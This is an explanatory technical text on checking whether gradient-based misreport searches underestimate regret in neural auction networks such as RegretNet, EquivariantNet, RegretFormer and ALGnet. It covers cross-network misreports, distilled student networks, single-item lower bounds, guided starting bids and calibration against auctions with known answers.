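A search that finds half of the regret leaves the auction's actual regret at twice its budget. A search as weak as the single start in the two-hill example leaves it at thirty times the budget. Before training settles, a low regret estimate also reduces the multiplier, which weakens the penalty on the violations the search does find.

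### Fifty steps against a thousand

Ivanov and colleagues measured regret again with a longer search to check whether their networks had stayed within a regret budget of either 0.1% or 0.01% of revenue. The search took 50 steps during training and 1,000 in validation, both with Adam and a step size of 0.1. They tested RegretNet, RegretFormer and EquivariantNet, which treats bidders and items the same way regardless of their order.

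The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives estimated regret divided by the budget, first with 50 steps and then with 1,000. A value above 1 means the network is over budget.

| Auction and budget | RegretNet | EquivariantNet | RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2, 0.01% | 0.94 → 1.27 | 0.92 → 2.37 | 1.31 → 2.52 |
| 2×3, 0.01% | 1.52 → 1.12 | 1.57 → 1.63 | 1.60 → 1.66 |
| 3×10, 0.01% | 0.90 → 3.71 | 1.05 → 1.46 | 0.88 → 1.15 |
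| 3×10, 0.1% | 0.89 → 1.09 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 1.03 → 0.88 |

The largest change was for RegretNet in the 3×10 auction with the tight budget, which allowed each bidder an average regret of about 0.00017. The training search found an average of 0.00015, just within the budget, but the validation search found 0.00062. By the training figures, the three networks in that row were about equally close to the budget. In validation, RegretNet's ratio was more than three times RegretFormer's.

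Across five auction sizes, two budgets and three networks, the estimate rose in 26 of 30 comparisons and fell in the other four. The median increase was 28%. The estimate more than doubled in three comparisons, all with the tight budget.

These falls don't contradict the lower-bound inequality, because validation used a separate set of 4,096 profiles. Three of the four falls were also smaller than the typical variation between training runs. The separate profiles make the increases harder to interpret too. Some of RegretNet's jump from 0.90 to 3.71 could come from the change of profiles, because a network may have less regret on the profiles it trained on than on new ones, whatever search is used. Isolating the effect of the extra steps would require running both searches on the same finished network and the same profiles.

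Ivanov and colleagues suggest using more search steps in training if the extra time is acceptable, but it could be long for large auctions. RegretFormer took 82 hours to train on the 3×10 auction with 50 steps per update. If the misreport search accounts for most of that time, training with 1,000 steps per update would take more than two months.

A ratio that barely changes is weak evidence of low regret, because extra steps help only if the search was still climbing when it stopped. According to You and colleagues, RegretFormer's standard evaluation uses a single random start for each bidder and profile. In the two-hill example, a search from one start that misses the narrow hill would give 0.002 after both 50 and 1,000 steps. RegretFormer's ratio in the 3×10 auction fell from 1.03 to 0.88 with the looser budget, but You and colleagues later used different starting bids and found far more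 regret in a RegretFormer trained for the same auction and budget.

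## Testing one network with misreports found on another

RegretFormer earned more revenue than its rivals at about the same estimated regret. Ivanov and colleagues, who presented the network at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, wanted to know whether its lead was genuine. Running the same search on every network couldn't settle this, because the search relies on gradients from the network under audit. They therefore took misreports optimised against one network and measured how much the same bids gained on another. This is possible for any two networks built for the same number of bidders and items, because a misreport is just a list of bids.

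### Three networks for the same auction

RegretNet reads all the bids as one long list. If two bidders swap places in the list, their outcomes may not simply swap too, even when nothing distinguishes the bidders except their position. Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design*, ruled this out with EquivariantNet. It keeps the bids in a table with one row per bidder and one column per item. In its simplest form, a layer replaces each entry $x_{ij}$ with

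$$y_{ij} = \sigma\big(w_1 x_{ij} + w_2\, \bar x_{\cdot j} + w_3\, \bar x_{i \cdot} + w_4\, \bar x + w_5\big)$$

where $\bar x_{\cdot j}$ is the average for item $j$ across bidders, $\bar x_{i\cdot}$ is the average for bidder $i$ across items, $\bar x$ is the average of the whole table and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. Every entry uses the same five weights. Reordering the bidders or items therefore reorders the output in the same way, and the layer works on a table of any size.

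RegretFormer starts with one layer of this kind and then applies attention, which weights the bids unequally instead of averaging them. One attention layer works along the rows of the table and another along the columns. The network then condenses the table into one summary for each bidder and one for each item. Multiplying a bidder's summary by an item's summary gives her score for that item, and the bidder's summary also determines the fraction she pays.

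With a regret budget of 0.1% of revenue, RegretFormer earned the most in four of the five auction sizes. Like RegretFormer, EquivariantNet ignores the order of bidders and items, but it earned only 5.744 in the 3×10 auction, against RegretFormer's 6.121. Ivanov and colleagues therefore credited RegretFormer's lead to its attention layers. Another possible explanation was that the search for profitable misreports worked less well through those layers, and that undetected violations supplied some of the extra revenue.

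### The cross-misreport formula

Let $b_i^{(k)}(w_2)$ be the misreport that a search on network $w_2$ returns for bidder $i$ on profile $v^{(k)}$. The cross-misreport regret of network $w_1$, averaged over $K$ profiles, is

$$\hat R_i^{\text{cross}}(w_1, w_2) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[u_i^{w_1}\big(v_i^{(k)}, (b_i^{(k)}(w_2), v_{-i}^{(k)})\big) - u_i^{w_1}\big(v_i^{(k)}, v^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

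Both utilities in the brackets come from $w_1$, the audited network, and $w_2$ only supplies the misreported bid. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the same network, the formula gives the ordinary regret estimate from a direct search. The published figures also average over bidders.

The test adds little computation once the networks exist. With three networks, an auditor runs three searches and gets nine regret estimates.

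The networks that supply the misreports need training, but they may take less time to train than the audited one. For the 3×10 auction, training took 82 hours for RegretFormer, 11 for EquivariantNet and less than 5 for RegretNet.

### Reading the matrix

The results form a matrix with one row for each audited network and one column for each source of misreports. The diagonal entries are the direct estimates, and the others use borrowed misreports. Comparisons should be made within a row, because all its entries measure the same auction. The gain from a misreport might vary within a column simply because some networks are less truthful than others.

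The two smoothed first-price auctions from earlier make a small example. In both, the bidder values the item at 0.8, and the winning threshold is 0.5 in auction A and 0.6 in auction B. A successful search returns a bid of about 0.565 on A and 0.64 on B, which gives this matrix:

| Gain on | A's misreport | B's misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.185 | 0.151 |
| B | 0.078 | 0.110 |

The largest entry in each row is on the diagonal, as it must be when both searches find the best bid.

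Now suppose the search on A starts at 0.1 and stalls at 0.11. The direct estimate for A drops to 0.0003, but B's misreport still gains 0.151 there. The search on A has therefore missed at least 0.15 of regret. Whenever an off-diagonal entry is above the diagonal, the difference sets a minimum for the search gap on those profiles:

$$R(w_1) - \hat R(w_1) \;\ge\; \hat R^{\text{cross}}(w_1, w_2) - \hat R(w_1)$$

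The inequality holds because the gain from any misreport, including a borrowed one, is a lower bound on true regret. In the example, the true gap is larger, about 0.185, because B's misreport isn't the best bid on A.

If the searches on A and B both stall near 0.1, all four entries are below 0.001. Neither row then has an entry much larger than its diagonal entry, and both auctions appear almost perfectly truthful.

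Researchers who study image classifiers use a similar warning sign. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that an attacker with full access to a model can do everything an attacker without access can. If attacks that don't use the model's gradients work better than attacks that do, the gradients are probably a poor guide for the search.

On one finished network and one fixed set of profiles, any excess over the diagonal entry, however small, proves that the direct search missed something. Noise matters when the auditor wants to know whether the shortfall is typical of new profiles or newly trained networks. Ivanov and colleagues trained each network three times, averaged the results, and disregarded any excess within one standard deviation. In their fixed-size experiments with the 0.1% budget, the standard deviation of regret averaged 0.00018.

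That is a rough guide because it measures how much regret varies between training runs, and a run that happens to produce a less truthful auction may raise every entry in its row. The standard deviation of the difference between two entries in the same row would be more informative.

### EquivariantNet on mixed auction sizes

The test's clearest detection came when Ivanov and colleagues trained each network on a mixture of ten auction sizes, from 2×3 to 3×7. RegretNet needs a fixed input size, so they filled the unused places in its input with zeros. The regret budget was again 0.1% of revenue. EquivariantNet had the highest average revenue at 2.889, followed by RegretFormer at 2.703 and RegretNet at 2.573.

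On direct misreports alone, EquivariantNet would also have seemed the most truthful. Its regret averaged 0.0028 across the ten sizes, compared with 0.0035 for RegretNet and 0.0039 for RegretFormer. The matrix for the 2×5 auction shows why that comparison was misleading:

| Regret of | RegretNet's misreports | EquivariantNet's misreports | RegretFormer's misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00362 | 0.00050 | 0.00115 |
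| EquivariantNet | 0.00726 | 0.00309 | 0.01270 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00188 | 0.00113 | 0.00391 |

Misreports found on RegretFormer gained 0.01270 on EquivariantNet, about four times as much as those found on EquivariantNet itself. The direct search on EquivariantNet had therefore missed at least three-quarters of the regret. Misreports found on RegretNet, which has a quite different structure, also gained more than twice as much as those from the direct search.

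In all ten auction sizes, misreports from both rivals gained more against EquivariantNet than its own did. The gap grew with the number of items. With two bidders, RegretFormer's misreports gained 2.1 times as much as EquivariantNet's own when there were three items, and 5.5 times as much when there were seven. For RegretNet and RegretFormer, the network's own misreports gained the most in every size.

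EquivariantNet's revenue also looked suspicious. When trained on a mix of ten sizes, it earned 2.646 in the 2×5 auction, compared with 2.437 when trained only on that size. Mixed-size training would not normally raise revenue by 9%. RegretNet earned 2.339 with either kind of training, and RegretFormer earned less than 1% more with mixed-size training.

The borrowed misreports change the ranking of the three auctions. Under the measure that Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg use, the square root of revenue minus the square root of total regret, the 2×5 scores are:

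| | Score from direct misreports | Score from the best source |
|---|---|---|
| EquivariantNet | 1.548 | 1.467 |
| RegretFormer | 1.484 | 1.484 |
| RegretNet | 1.444 | 1.444 |

EquivariantNet drops from first place to second. Its total regret is almost 1% of revenue, nearly ten times the budget, and that is only a lower bound. Ivanov and colleagues reported the higher regret figures beside its revenue and left EquivariantNet out of their next experiment, which used auction sizes that the networks hadn't seen in training.

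One of the fixed-size experiments also suggests that a network's own misreports can understate its regret. In the 1×2 auction, EquivariantNet's regret was 0.00071 on its own misreports, 0.00102 on RegretNet's and 0.00129 on RegretFormer's. The larger increase is about three times the typical standard deviation. EquivariantNet had the lowest regret of the three networks when each was tested on its own misreports, yet its revenue of 0.586 was the furthest above 0.550, the most any truthful auction can earn in this setting. With the other networks' misreports, its regret becomes the highest of the three, which is more consistent with its revenue.

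### RegretFormer on fixed auction sizes

RegretFormer was the network that had prompted the test, and it passed. These are the results for the 3×10 auction, with RegretFormer listed first:

| Regret of | RegretFormer's misreports | RegretNet's misreports | EquivariantNet's misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretFormer | 0.00222 | 0.00178 | 0.00178 |
| RegretNet | 0.00012 | 0.00198 | 0.00035 |
| EquivariantNet | 0.00014 | 0.00035 | 0.00168 |

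RegretFormer's own misreports gained 0.00222, while those from each rival network gained 0.00178. Its own misreports also gained the most in the 1×2 and 2×3 auctions. RegretNet's misreports gained slightly more in 2×2 (0.00065 against 0.00059), as did EquivariantNet's in 2×5 (0.00120 against 0.00109). Both differences are within the usual variation between runs. Ivanov and colleagues found no evidence that RegretFormer underestimates its regret.

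This result is much weaker evidence than a detection would have been, because borrowed misreports can expose a violation only if they also produce gains on the audited network. In the RegretNet row, RegretNet's own misreports gained 0.00198, but RegretFormer's gained only 0.00012 on that network, 6% as much. Even if a direct search on RegretNet had returned an estimate as low as 0.00013, RegretFormer's misreports would not have shown that it was too low.

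Transfer to RegretNet also got worse as the auctions grew. When tested on RegretNet, misreports found on RegretFormer gained 94% as much as RegretNet's own in the 1×2 auction, 40% in 2×5 and 6% in 3×10. The cross-test is most needed in large auctions, because an exhaustive search is impossible there.

Misreports transferred to RegretFormer much better. In the 3×10 auction, misreports found on each rival network gained 80% as much as those found on RegretFormer itself. But that percentage is relative to the regret found by the search on RegretFormer, not its true regret. If that search found only a small part of the true regret, the rivals' misreports captured an even smaller part.

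The three searches could easily have shared a weakness, because they used the same settings, apparently with only one random start. If all three missed the narrow hills, the borrowed misreports would also come from broad hills, and the matrix would show nothing wrong. You and colleagues, who later found far more regret in a RegretFormer by using a stronger search, call checks of this kind necessary but not sufficient.

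The cross-test is better suited to Ivanov and colleagues' narrower question of whether one fixed search works worse on RegretFormer than on its rivals. Even for that question, the answer depends on how well misreports found on one network transfer to another.

### When misreports transfer

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from image classifiers, where researchers alter an image to fool one model (the surrogate) and then try it on another (the target). *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies two main factors: how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Both could help explain the lopsided 3×10 results, in which misreports transferred well to RegretFormer but poorly from it. RegretFormer has about four times as many parameters as RegretNet. A network that gives bidders more ways to gain from misreporting would also be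 more exposed to misreports found on other networks. Three networks are too few to test either explanation.

Chance in training also affects how well attacks transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compares surrogates that differ in the random choice of weights used for training. Attacks made on two such surrogates had noticeably different success rates against 100 target models. The experiments also indicate that it is hard to predict whether a particular altered image will fool a particular target.

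An auditor should therefore borrow misreports from several training runs of each architecture. Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues released their code with three trained copies of each network for each of the five fixed sizes. That makes nine networks per size, so an auditor could test each one with misreports from the other eight. Their repository lists the mixed-size experiments as still to be added, so anyone repeating the EquivariantNet result would probably have to retrain those networks.

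Choosing a source network by its architecture isn't reliable either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), attacks transferred weakly between classifiers with the same architecture when training had made only one of them robust. Robust classifiers with different architectures could share more weaknesses. If auction networks behave the same way, the strength of the regret penalty in training may affect transfer as much as the choice between attention and fully connected layers.

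A weak model can look safe when attacks fail to transfer to it. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe a classifier whose accuracy barely changed under transferred attacks, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%. They warn that transfer depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

### Taking the best misreport on each profile

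The cross-test can get more out of the misreports it already has. The published matrices give each source's average gain, and the highest average in a row serves as the regret estimate. But different sources may succeed on different profiles. Suppose two sources produce these gains on the same audited network:

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Source 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
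| Best on each profile | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

Picking the source with the best average gives 0.20. Picking the best misreport on each profile gives 0.35, which is closer to the true regret. If $g_s^{(k)}$ is the gain from source $s$ on profile $k$, then

$$\max_s \frac{1}{K}\sum_k g_s^{(k)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \max_s g_s^{(k)}$$

The two sides are equal only if one source is at least as good as all the others on every profile. Combining sources takes no extra evaluations of the network, since the auditor has already computed every gain. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition of robustness for classifiers that uses the same order, taking the worst altered version of each input and then averaging over inputs.

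The truthful bid should also count as a source, with a gain of zero. The cross-misreport formula averages losses together with gains, so a borrowed misreport that gains 0.01 on half the profiles and loses 0.01 on the rest has an average gain of zero. A bidder who used it only on the profiles where it gains, and bid truthfully on the rest, would gain 0.005 on average.

In the two-profile example, source 1 could be the network's own search and source 2 a rival's. The rival's average of 0.15 is below the direct estimate of 0.20, so the network passes the usual test, even though its own search missed all the regret on profile 2. Comparing the two sources on each profile separately reveals the missed regret.

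In the 3×10 auction, the published averages put the combined estimate for RegretFormer between 0.00222, the largest entry in the row, and 0.00578, the sum of all three, if none of the misreports lose money. The estimate would be at the lower end if RegretFormer's own misreports were always the best, and at the upper end if the three sources always succeeded in different cases. For RegretNet the range is only 0.00198 to 0.00245, because misreports from the other networks gained little.

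### Distilling the audited network

The network used to find misreports has to compute nearly the same auction as the audited network, or its misreports may not transfer. It also has to give the search different gradients, or the search may fail in the same places. These requirements tend to conflict, but distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, offers a way to meet both. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher, and the student can have a different architecture. Researchers also use distillation to obtain auction networks simple enough for exact verification.

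Ivanov and colleagues trained RegretNet and EquivariantNet students to copy already trained RegretFormer teachers. They then searched for misreports on each student and tried them on its teacher. Uesato and colleagues note that this kind of attack can be highly effective on classifiers when the surrogate model has learned to match its target.

The student's loss measures how far its outputs are from the teacher's. For allocations, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

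$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j} z_{ij}^{\text{teacher}} \log \frac{z_{ij}^{\text{teacher}}}{z_{ij}^{\text{student}}}$$

The divergence is zero when the two networks allocate every item with the same probabilities. If the teacher sells an item to a bidder with probability 0.9 and otherwise keeps it, while the student sells it to that bidder with probability 0.8, the divergence is 0.037. The fraction that each bidder pays also lies between 0 and 1, so the loss treats it as the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and compares the two networks' fractions in the same way.

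The student learns to match the teacher on true valuations and on the misreports that a search on the student finds. If it trained on true valuations alone, it might copy the teacher well on ordinary bids but reward some unusual bid that the teacher doesn't. The search would then lead to that bid, which would be useless against the teacher. Training on the misreports corrects these errors as the search finds them.

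If the copy is close enough, transfer is guaranteed. Suppose that, for every possible bid, a bidder's utility on the student is within $\varepsilon$ of her utility on the teacher. A gain is the difference between two utilities, so any misreport's gains on the two networks differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. If the teacher's true regret is $R$, its best misreport gains at least $R - 2\varepsilon$ on the student. The student's best misreport gains at least as much there, and therefore gains at least

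$$R - 4\varepsilon$$

on the teacher. This assumes that the search finds the student's best misreport.

The table shows the results with RegretNet as the student and a regret budget of 0.1%.

| Auction | Teacher's regret, own misreports | Teacher's regret, student's misreports | Student's regret, own misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | 0.00087 | 0.00051 | 0.00090 |
| 2×2 | 0.00057 | 0.00068 | 0.00148 |
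| 2×3 | 0.00097 | 0.00129 | 0.00415 |
| 2×5 | 0.00112 | 0.00106 | 0.00416 |
| 3×10 | 0.00238 | 0.00258 | 0.02713 |

Ivanov and colleagues again found no sign that RegretFormer's own search was worse, because the student's misreports never gained substantially more on the teacher than the teacher's own did. In the 3×10 auction, the student's misreports gained 0.00258 and the teacher's own gained 0.00238. That difference means little, because two direct estimates for RegretFormer in this auction differed by more: 0.00179 in the main revenue comparison and 0.00222 in the cross-test.

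The 2×3 result is harder to dismiss because the student's misreports gained a third more than the teacher's own, while direct estimates of RegretFormer's regret in that auction varied only between 0.00089 and 0.00097 across all the experiments. The missed regret is small in absolute terms, but the test was meant to detect this pattern.

Misreports found on the EquivariantNet students never gained more than those found on the teacher. In the 1×2 auction, the search on the EquivariantNet student found a regret of 0.00066, but the teacher's misreports gained 0.00120 on the same student. There was a similar shortfall in the cross-test for an EquivariantNet trained in the usual way. Here the network was copying RegretFormer's auction, so the shortfall may come from the difficulty of searching through EquivariantNet's layers, regardless of which auction the network has learned.

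In the 3×10 auction, the RegretNet student earned almost the same revenue as its teacher, 6.169 against 6.153, but its regret was more than ten times as high. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the student's training may have got stuck at an inferior solution, or that its architecture may be unable to represent an auction with such high revenue and low regret. Training may also have got stuck when RegretNet and EquivariantNet learned from scratch and earned less than RegretFormer. They count the student's higher regret as further evidence that RegretFormer is better.

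That argument assumes the teacher's regret is as low as the two searches indicate, but the 3×10 copy wasn't close enough to the teacher to establish this. The student's misreports gained 0.02713 on the student and 0.00258 on the teacher. The difference can be at most $2\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.012, about five times the teacher's estimated regret. With an error that large, the guarantee can't rule out a true regret of 0.05 for the teacher, even if the search on the student was perfect. The student may have copied the teacher badly and added regret, or the teacher may have had just as much regret at bids that neither search covered. A stronger search on the teacher is needed to distinguish these explanations.

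## Detecting underestimated regret with lower bounds and stronger search

An auditor can also detect a weak search without a second network. In January 2026, You and colleagues proposed two quick calculations to compare with a regret estimate, and a better way to choose the starting bids for a gradient search. They tested all three on ALGnet, whose standard evaluation uses 300 random starts of 300 steps each, with a step size of 0.001.

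### Misreporting one item at a time

Suppose a bidder misreports her value for item $j$ and bids truthfully on everything else. The most she can gain is

$$r_{ij}(v) = \max_{b_{ij}}\; u_i\big(v_i, ((b_{ij}, v_{i,-j}), v_{-i})\big) - u_i(v_i, v)$$

where $v_{i,-j}$ stands for her true values for the other items. Her regret is at least as large as the best of these single-item gains:

$$r_i(v) \;\ge\; \max_j\, r_{ij}(v)$$

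A bidder's regret is the maximum gain over every bid she could submit, including bids that change only item $j$. Her regret is therefore at least the largest $r_{ij}(v)$ over all items.

This bound takes little computation. With 1,000 levels per item, a bidder in a ten-item auction has 10,000 single-item misreports on each profile, compared with $10^{30}$ possible bids. For the 3×10 auction, the calculation took You and colleagues about five minutes.

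A regret estimate below the lower bound proves that the search underestimated regret. In the 3×10 auction, ALGnet's standard search gives a regret of 0.00156, but the lower bound is 0.00217. The search therefore missed at least 28% of the regret, and a bidder could have done better by changing a single number in her bid.

The table shows the ALGnet results for five auction sizes. The reference column comes from an exhaustive grid search for two items and from 1,000 random starts of 2,000 steps each for ten items.

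| Auction | Standard search | Single-item bound | Item-wise sum | Guided starts | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | 0.00027 | 0.00023 | 0.00036 | 0.00028 | 0.00028 |
| 2×2 | 0.00071 | 0.00059 | 0.00077 | 0.00071 | 0.00072 |
| 5×2 | 0.00038 | 0.00032 | 0.00039 | 0.00038 | 0.00039 |
| 3×10 | 0.00156 | 0.00217 | 0.00628 | 0.00473 | 0.00478 |
| 5×10 | 0.00248 | 0.00249 | 0.00550 | 0.00525 | 0.00524 |

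In the 5×10 auction, the standard search result is also just below the bound, but the difference is too small to matter. Elsewhere in the paper, a search with the same settings gives 0.00261. As with borrowed misreports, comparing the search result with the bound on each profile would reveal more than comparing their averages.

A search can still underestimate regret when its estimate is above the bound, because the best misreport may change several items at once. With two items, the bound was about 82% of the exact regret in all three auctions. With ten items, it was less than half of the best available estimate.

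### Adding up the items

You and colleagues also add the single-item gains together, which gives what they call item-wise regret. It needs no further evaluations of the network. Since none of the gains is negative,

$$\sum_j r_{ij}(v) \;\le\; m \max_j r_{ij}(v) \;\le\; m\, r_i(v)$$

so the sum is at most $m$ times the true regret. It can overstate regret because the gains may not add up in practice. If misreporting any one of ten items earns the same discount of 0.01, and misreporting several earns no more than that, the sum is 0.10 but the regret is 0.01.

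You et al. say that the sum isn't an upper bound, because some misreports are beneficial only in combination. In the table, however, the sum is never below the reference.

A small example shows how badly the sum can fail. One bidder faces two items. She receives item 1 with a probability equal to her bid on item 2, and item 2 with a probability equal to her bid on item 1. She pays $b_1 b_2$, which is half the reported value of her allocation, so the payment has the form that RegretNet uses. Her utility is

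$$v_1 b_2 + v_2 b_1 - b_1 b_2$$

and her gain over bidding truthfully works out as

$$-(b_1 - v_1)(b_2 - v_2)$$

The bidder gains nothing by misreporting only one value, but she does gain by overstating one and understating the other. For example, if she values each item at 0.5, a bid of (1, 0) gets her item 2 for certain at no charge, and she gains 0.25.

Both the single-item bound and the item-wise sum are zero on every profile, while the bidder's regret is $\max(v_1, v_2) - v_1 v_2$. For uniform values, this regret averages $5/12$ (about 0.417), which is more than the auction's revenue of 0.25 from truthful bids.

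You et al. argue that large errors of this kind occur only when a mechanism severely violates truthfulness, and that most trained auctions are nearly truthful. But an auditor can't assume this, because the audit is meant to establish whether the auction is nearly truthful. The item-wise sum is a rough guide to how much regret a search should find, but the only lower bound it proves is the sum divided by $m$, and the single-item bound is always at least as high.

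### Longer runs and more restarts

A more familiar check is to make the search longer and see whether the estimate rises. You and colleagues did this for ALGnet in the 3×10 auction:

| Steps per start | 300 starts | 500 starts | 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00014 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |
| 300 | 0.00156 | 0.00186 | 0.00259 |
| 500 | 0.00389 | 0.00411 | 0.00446 |
| 1,000 | 0.00463 | 0.00467 | 0.00477 |
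| 2,000 | 0.00467 | 0.00469 | 0.00478 |

With 300 starts, the regret estimate at 2,000 steps is three times the standard estimate and 33 times the estimate at 100 steps. When the network and profiles are fixed, a rise like this proves that the shorter search missed some regret.

The number of steps probably matters so much because, if the search uses Adam, 300 steps this small can move a bid by only about 0.3 on each item. About 0.6% of random starts are close enough to reach the best misreport if it lies in the middle of the range on all ten items ($0.6^{10}$), and about six in a million are if it lies in a corner ($0.3^{10}$). With 1,000 steps, a bid can cross the whole range, and the estimates level off at about that number of steps.

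You and colleagues also tested each network with the search settings used for the others. On ALGnet, a single start with 1,000 steps of size 0.1, the standard setting for RegretFormer, found a regret of 0.00389, two and a half times what ALGnet's own 300 starts found. ALGnet's settings also did badly on RegretNet, finding 0.00040 where RegretNet's own settings found 0.00162. But on RegretFormer the small step size found by far the most regret, so no single step size is safe for every network.

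A plateau in the regret found by stronger search is weaker evidence than a rise, because extra steps can't move a run off the local maximum it has reached, and extra starts may all miss a higher one.

Suppose that on every profile there is also a deviation worth 0.15, and that one random start in a million leads to it. A search with 300 starts would find it on 0.03% of profiles, and a search with 1,000 starts on 0.1%. Going from 300 starts to 1,000 would raise the average estimate by about 0.0001, although the true regret is 0.15. The measured rise for ALGnet at 2,000 steps was 0.00011. The sweep therefore can't rule out such deviations for ALGnet, though it doesn't show that they exist.

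In the sweep, the estimate didn't clearly level off as the number of starts increased. At 2,000 steps, it rose by 0.00002 between 300 and 500 starts, and by 0.00009 between 500 and 1,000. Testing more starts would take a long time, because the search with 1,000 starts already took 47.6 hours.

### Better starting bids

Instead of adding more random starts, You and colleagues choose starts that are likely to lead somewhere useful. They first run the single-item grid search, which gives the best misreport for each item on its own. They then start gradient ascent from five groups of bids:

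1. One bid that combines the best single-item misreports for all the items.
2. $m$ bids that each use the best misreport for one item and the true values for the rest.
3. $k$ copies of the combined bid with random Gaussian noise added.
4. $k$ copies of the truthful bid with random Gaussian noise added.
5. $k$ bids drawn uniformly at random.

The total is $1 + m + 3k$ starts. For RegretNet and ALGnet, You et al. set $k = 0$, leaving only the first two groups, or 11 starts in a ten-item auction. For RegretFormer, they needed $k = 80$, or 251 starts with ten items. The noise there has a standard deviation of 0.6 on a range of width 1, so the noisy copies are spread widely around the original bids.

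Guided starts found about as much regret as a long random search in far less time. In the 5×10 auction, guided starts found a regret of 0.00525 in ALGnet in 1.19 hours, while 1,000 random starts of 2,000 steps found 0.00524 in 216.9 hours. In the 3×10 auction, guided starts took 0.27 hours and found 0.00473, slightly less than the 0.00478 from the long random search.

Those small differences don't reliably rank the two methods. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.00519 for the guided 5×10 search and 0.00472 for what seems to be the same long search in 3×10. The two methods agree to within about 1%.

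Guided starts can also find more regret than a long random search. In the 5×10 auction, RegretNet's standard evaluation, which runs 1,000 random starts for 2,000 steps each, found a regret of 0.00472. Guided starts found 0.00525, about 11% more. In the 3×10 auction, both methods found 0.00162.

Exhaustive search over the full grid provides a check for small auctions. In 2×2, guided starts found regret of 0.00071 and the full grid found 0.00072, and the results for 1×2 and 5×2 were just as close. But ALGnet's standard search also came within 0.00001 of the full grid in all three auctions, yet it missed two-thirds of the regret in 3×10. Success with two items is therefore weak evidence that a finder works with ten.

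In the ten-item auctions, both of the searches being compared are gradient searches on the same network. Their agreement is reassuring because they start from very different bids, but both could miss the same narrow peak in the bidder's utility.

The earlier two-item example shows a risk of setting $k = 0$. Every single-item misreport there earns the same as the truthful bid. If the grid search settles ties in favour of the truthful bid, every start in the first two groups is the truthful bid. The gradient there is zero, so the search never moves and finds no regret. Almost any random start would lead the search to one of the two profitable corners. Keeping some noisy and random starts adds little computation compared with the long search, so an auditor who doesn't know the network has no good reason to leave them out.

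If guided search also keeps the best bid along each path, its estimate can't fall below the single-item bound, because the second group starts from the bids that define that bound.

### Testing the finder on a known answer

None of these checks measures how much regret a finder usually misses. To measure that, the auditor can run the finder on a mechanism whose regret she already knows, as a positive control. A natural choice is the first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values. Its average regret is exactly 1/6, so a finder that reports much less has failed.

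Even this simple control can detect underestimation by a finder that compares only the final bids of its runs. With a step size of 0.001, plain gradient ascent lowers a winning bid by 0.001 at each step. Suppose the bidder's value is 0.8 and her rival bids 0.5. A run that starts just above 0.8 reaches a bid just above 0.5 after 300 steps, so with many starts the finder reports nearly the full regret of 0.3. After 600 steps, every run's bid is a losing one, and the finder reports zero regret.

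Economists have used auctions with known solutions to check similar software. *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) reports that a solver for finding the best bidding strategy returned half the bidder's value in a first-price auction, the known equilibrium. In a second-price auction, it correctly returned the truthful bid. This second result is a negative control, which checks that the solver doesn't report a gain where none exists. Dütting and colleagues' heat map of a nearly truthful auction is also closer to a negative control.

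The known answer used in a control must match what the bidder is assumed to know when she misreports. The figure of 1/6 assumes that she can tailor her misreport to the rival's bid. If she has to choose without knowing that bid, her best strategy against a truthful rival is to bid half her value, which gains only 1/12 on average.

*Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) compares estimated and known losses in 12 first-price settings with two to ten bidders. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but weren't exact. Kohring and colleagues estimated the largest possible gain by searching a grid of bids, but found that measuring the distance to the known equilibrium strategy detected smaller deviations.

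A grid can miss a gain when utility jumps between grid points. In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) proved that a sufficiently fine grid works for first-price auctions under mild conditions, if the gain is averaged over rivals' bids. The location of the jump varies with those bids, so few jumps fall between any two neighbouring grid points. The result doesn't directly cover regret on a single profile, where the whole gain can depend on one jump.

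*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides the most detailed calibration, using first-price takeover auctions between two bidders. The finder is a neural network that learns to bid against a fixed strategy, and the target is exploitability, the average amount the two bidders could gain by responding optimally to each other. Naboulsi mixed an equilibrium strategy with random bids in different proportions, which produced strategies whose exact exploitability was easy to compute. Payoffs in these games are on a larger scale than in the auctions above.

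| Information per bidder | Exact exploitability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| One signal | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| One signal | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Three signals | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| Three signals | 0.050 | 0.028 |

The finder was accurate for large violations but missed nearly half of the small ones. According to Naboulsi, estimates are reliable above about 0.04 when each bidder has one noisy signal of the target's value, and above about 0.10 when each has three.

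This calibration helps interpret an estimate of zero. Exploitability cannot be calculated exactly with eight signals, and the finder reported zero for the trained strategies. Naboulsi takes this to mean an exploitability below about 0.04, but a limit of 0.10 or more would be safer because the threshold had already reached 0.10 with three signals.

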